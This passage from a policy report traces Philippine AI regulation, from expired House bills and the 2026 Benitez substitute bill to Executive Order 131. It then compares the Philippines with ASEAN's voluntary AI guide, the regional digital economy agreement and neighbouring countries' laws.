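House Bills 7396 and 7913 expired when the 19th Congress ended in mid-2025, so their supporters had to file new bills in the next one. House Bill 73 brought back AIDA, and House Bill 13 proposed a bill of rights, a council and a board much like those in House Bill 7913. House Bills 2827 and 3195 each listed five rights, according to *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026).

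Representative Javier Miguel Benitez, who leads the House working group on AI, combined 26 bills and several other proposals into one substitute bill. He presented it on 30 June 2026 at a summit organised by the accounting firm KPMG and the Management Association of the Philippines, the business group that Pascual once headed. "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk," he said, according to The Manila Times. He argued that a credible AI law would be an asset to Philippine business.

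The bill would create a Philippine AI Commission under the DICT. The commission could use its powers only after meeting set readiness requirements, which partly answers the concern about staff and money. The bill would also give people who use AI a bill of rights and ban some of the most harmful uses of AI, including creating abuse imagery and manipulating votes. Its registration requirement is narrower than the AIDA proposal's because it covers AI systems but not the companies behind them.

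Participants at a University of the Philippines forum on the bill in May 2026 broadly supported a law but agreed less about who should enforce it. UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026) gives the results of live polls among the 138 participants, who came from government, business, universities and civil society. About 82 percent wanted Congress to set general principles and let agencies write the detailed rules, and 92 percent supported imprisonment as a penalty. Asked where to put a regulator, 39 percent chose the DICT, 35 percent the DOST and 17 percent the Office of the President. The published results do not mention the DTI as an option. The participants were a small group with an interest in the subject, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion.

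The working group was still discussing the bill on 13 July 2026. Tech for Good Institute's *Governance Meets Reality* (2026), an overview of Philippine technology policy as of August, listed AI governance among measures still only proposed. There is no sign that either chamber had passed the bill by early December.

### The executive order of November 2026

The executive branch adopted its own rules first. In June 2026 the DICT and the Civil Service Commission issued a circular that sets accountability and data protection requirements for AI in government. Baker McKenzie's *Philippines launches responsible AI governance framework* (2026) explained that the circular also affects some private companies, because agencies must make sure that outside suppliers meet the same standards.

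Meanwhile, the Department of Economy, Planning, and Development was finishing its national governance framework. Its secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, said in September that Marcos had recommended changes to make the framework "more workable and flexible". The framework was to become the government's formal AI policy, while the DOST and the DICT kept running AI programmes, according to the Inquirer's *AI governance framework coming*. On 12 November 2026, Marcos signed Executive Order 131, which adopted a national framework. The new National AI Council will coordinate and supervise the government's AI work, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026).

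The executive order is in place, but Congress has not passed a general AI law. News reports on the order mention no licences or fines for private companies.

| Measure | Who would be in charge | What companies would have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAISR 2.0 (2024) | The DTI, with an expert committee | Nothing specific | Other departments have taken over most of its work |
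| House Bill 7396 (2023), refiled as House Bill 73 | AIDA, under the Office of the President | Register, and meet licensing and certification requirements | First version expired; second not enacted |
| Benitez substitute bill (2026) | Philippine AI Commission, under the DICT | Register AI systems and avoid prohibited uses | Not enacted |
| Executive Order 131 (2026) | National AI Council | No direct duties reported | Signed on 12 November |

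The planning department's framework resembles the DTI's roadmap, NAISR 2.0, in pairing infrastructure with ethics. The April draft called for better access to data and infrastructure, a human-centred approach and protection of data privacy, according to tfa.ph's *Governance framework on AI soon out* (2026). Rosemarie Edillon, an undersecretary at the planning department, said the aim was a "trusted, inclusive, and ethical AI ecosystem" that would make the country more competitive, a goal consistent with Pascual's views.

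The risk-based tools in the final version go further, since they would let officials treat a chatbot differently from a medical system. The Benitez bill has less in common with the roadmap. NAISR 2.0 proposed oversight by specialists, but it is not known to have called for an AI regulator, a list of banned uses or enforceable rights.

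## Singapore, ASEAN and the choice between guidance and law

In 2024, most governments in Southeast Asia were relying on voluntary guidance for AI, while the Philippine Congress was considering bills that would have imposed legal duties. Pascual looked abroad in this period mainly for partners and investors.

### The visit to Singapore

On 7 June 2024, less than four weeks before he launched NAISR 2.0, Pascual visited Singapore's Smart Nation Group, which guides the country's digital transformation. He was with a Philippine mission on "Industry 4.0", the use of automation and data in industry. He met Andrea Phua, a senior director of the National AI Group in Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, according to Manila Bulletin. They discussed AI trends and how both countries could develop a "robust AI ecosystem".

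Pascual proposed cooperation in general terms, and the newspaper mentioned no joint project or signed agreement. He said the Philippines aimed to "drive economic growth, enhance public services" and become a competitive leader in AI by working with bodies like the Smart Nation Group. The DTI also hoped to meet foreign collaborators before it opened CAIR the next month. A Singaporean association had already helped to organise the AI Asia Expo in Manila seven months earlier.

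Regulation, ethics and safety do not appear in the newspaper's account of the meeting. Governance may still have come up, because a plan for developing AI can include rules for it, but Pascual did not mention governance in his published remarks.

Singapore would have been a good country to ask about AI governance. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* describes its approach as voluntary frameworks, backed by an AI safety institute that does technical testing and a foundation that encourages companies to adopt responsible practices. But Singapore was also the obvious commercial partner. It received 80 percent of the venture capital invested in AI companies in ASEAN countries from 2015 to 2024, and it has about 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, compared with roughly 0.2 in the Philippines.

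### Neighbours as competitors and partners

Pascual's remark in November 2023 that 83 percent of Southeast Asian countries were developing AI strategies was also about competitiveness. The DTI press release printed by SunStar puts the figure in the same sentence as his claim that the Philippines was becoming a "Center of Excellence". He was speaking to technology companies and investors, and probably wanted to show them that the whole region was serious about AI. He is not reported to have argued that the Philippines should copy its neighbours' rules or coordinate with them. National AI strategies are often mostly plans for skills, research and investment, so the figure is weak evidence about regulation.

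The source of the figure is unclear. ASEAN had ten members at the time, and no whole number of countries out of ten comes to 83 percent. Five out of six does, so the figure may cover only the region's larger economies. The OECD found that six of those ten countries had an explicit AI strategy as of December 2025.

In August 2023, Pascual joined the other ASEAN economic ministers in Semarang, Indonesia, where they finalised the framework for negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a treaty on digital trade that would eventually cover AI. Manila Bulletin's *ASEAN ministers finalize digital economic framework* (2023) does not quote him on AI.

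Pascual is not known to have commented on the ASEAN Guide or the European Union's AI Act. He came closest in his 2022 speech on business ethics, when he mentioned regulation in the European Union and the United Kingdom. His other known references to foreign countries concern partnership and competitiveness more than regulatory models.

### The ASEAN Guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting in Singapore that ended on 2 February 2024. Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, describes it as a "practical guide" for organisations that develop or use AI commercially, rather than a set of policies for governments. Its seven principles cover transparency, fairness, security and safety, reliability, human control, data governance, and accountability.

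A company that followed the guide would assess the risks of an AI system, test it, and make particular people responsible for it. The company would also build in a way for a person to take over if the system began to cause harm, as a driver might in an autonomous car. The guide sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

The ASEAN guide drew on the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which were also the source of the definition Pascual used in 2022. His language was therefore close to ASEAN's, but there is no evidence that he helped to write the guide or supported it. The guide came from the digital ministers, so it was probably more a matter for the DICT than for his department.

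A government that puts industry first has several reasons to prefer a guide like this to a statute:

- **Cost.** Companies avoid licences and fines, and can adopt the practices that suit them. Some technology executives said the guide would reduce the burden of compliance and leave more room for innovation, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, House speaker says*, a Reuters report.
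- **Limited knowledge.** At a forum with businesses in June 2024, officials from Indonesia and Malaysia said that governments had chosen voluntary rules because they were still learning how different industries use AI. They also had few staff who understood it. The ASEAN Secretariat, which reported these remarks in a business bulletin, called the guide "business-friendly".
- **Speed.** Ministers can revise a guide as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature. They extended this one to generative AI in 2025.

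The cost argument is weaker than it looks. Fong pointed out that even voluntary safeguards require technical, risk management and compliance staff, and that compliance costs the smallest firms the most per employee. A small firm that skipped the safeguards would save money, but its customers would lose the protection. Fong thought a light-touch approach suited a region with uneven capacity, but warned that it could also make the guide ineffective.

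A voluntary guide also does little to reduce legal uncertainty, which the DTI had twice listed as an obstacle to AI adoption. A company that follows all seven principles may still not know what a court would require of it.

### Romualdez's plan for a regional law

In January 2024, about two weeks before ministers endorsed the guide, Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the Philippines would propose a legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. He wanted to base the framework on the country's own draft legislation and offer it "as a gift to the ASEAN".

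Romualdez's argument was largely economic. He said the BPO industry was "now under severe threat" from generative AI, and he expected its workers to learn new skills to work with the technology. Pascual also saw training as the answer, but did not connect the threat to jobs with a need for legislation. He is not known to have commented on Romualdez's proposal.

The plan faced serious obstacles. ASEAN has no legislature, so its members would have had to negotiate a treaty or pass similar laws of their own. BusinessWorld noted that members' rules on censorship, intellectual property and misinformation varied widely. The Philippines also needed a law to use as a model, but Congress had not passed one when the country's year as chair began. Romualdez could promote a bill in the House, but Marcos would chair ASEAN.

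### The Philippines as ASEAN chair in 2026

In May 2025, Marcos backed a proposed ASEAN centre of excellence for AI. He called the plan a "strategic approach to digital governance", according to Manila Bulletin's *Marcos backs ASEAN AI center, urges ethical tech governance, digital investment* (2025), and said the benefits of AI should reach all parts of society.

As ASEAN chair, the Philippines concentrated on helping small businesses use AI. At a summit in Cebu on 8 May 2026, ASEAN leaders welcomed a Philippine proposal for an "AI MSME Hub" to give micro, small and medium enterprises access to AI tools, training, advice and shared computing power. They also looked forward to an AI summit that the Philippines would host in September to gather ideas from the private sector. The economic section of the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026) refers several times to "responsible" AI but contains no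 proposal for a regional AI law.

The leaders also planned a declaration on "AI-Powered MSME Growth." PTV News, the state broadcaster, said in the headline of *ASEAN rewrites charter for first time in nearly 20 years* that ASEAN had adopted an AI accord in Cebu, but in the chair's statement the leaders said only that they looked forward to adopting the declaration. PTV News also reported that Marcos said uses of AI in areas such as energy forecasting and social protection should remain accountable and follow international standards.

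Pascual had left office almost two years earlier and had no known part in this agenda, though it has much in common with his own. In November 2026, Finance Secretary Frederick Go called for responsible AI adoption to support jobs and business growth, a position similar to Pascual's in 2023 (Silvestre, 2026, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*).

Industry groups did some work on their own rules. *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework* (Magsaysay, 2026) reports that Southeast Asian banking associations agreed at a meeting in Manila that month to work towards a common baseline for how banks govern AI. The agreement is close to the code of conduct that Pascual had asked AI practitioners to write in 2022, although it covers only one industry.

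### The digital economy agreement

The main legal result of the Philippine chairmanship was the DEFA, which ministers signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It is due to take effect in mid-May 2027, 180 days after the signing. A DTI official had told Ochave that the Philippines would also have to ratify it.

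Unlike the AI bills in Congress, the DEFA is a treaty, so its obligations fall on governments and would normally reach companies only through national law. AI is a small part of it. When negotiators finished their work in May, a statement from ASEAN (2026) gave AI as an example of "emerging technologies", one of nine areas that the agreement covers. The chair's statement from Cebu had described this part as "cooperation". The first projects could include payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but Cepeda mentioned none on AI. Countries that are ready can start on a project while others join later.

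ASEAN's digital economy agreement could make it harder for officials to inspect AI systems, depending on how its source code clause is worded. Singapore's trade ministry said the agreement broke new ground by addressing AI and the protection of source code, according to *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026). In other trade agreements, source code clauses restrict when a government can make a foreign company hand over its software code, usually with exceptions for regulators.

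### National laws in the region

Binding rules on AI have come mainly from individual countries. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, sorts systems by risk and gives developers and users heavier duties where the potential harm is greater. In *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation*, Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz (2026) described Malaysia and Thailand as moving in the same direction, with drafts that borrow heavily from the European Union's AI Act.

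| Country | Main approach | General AI law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Legal duties based on risk | In force since March |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines and a national AI office | Government drafting a bill |
| Thailand | Voluntary standards | Government refining draft principles |
| Indonesia | National strategy and an ethics circular | None, but government drafting binding presidential regulations |
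| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks, with testing and guidance | None |
| Philippines | National framework under an executive order | Bills before Congress |

ASEAN's own guidance remained voluntary. According to the OECD, the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030 lets each government place itself at one of three levels of policy development and suggests steps for each level. This avoids holding Singapore and Laos to the same timetable, but leaves each government to decide how far to go.

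Bayongan and colleagues argued that the important divide is between states with the capacity to experiment with flexible governance and states that may need a clearer legal basis. Singapore can make voluntary rules work partly because it has experts to test systems and advise companies. The Philippines has far fewer, so it could not expect the same results from copying Singapore's frameworks. A partnership with Singapore could have helped to train more experts, but Pascual is not known to have asked for such help on his visit.
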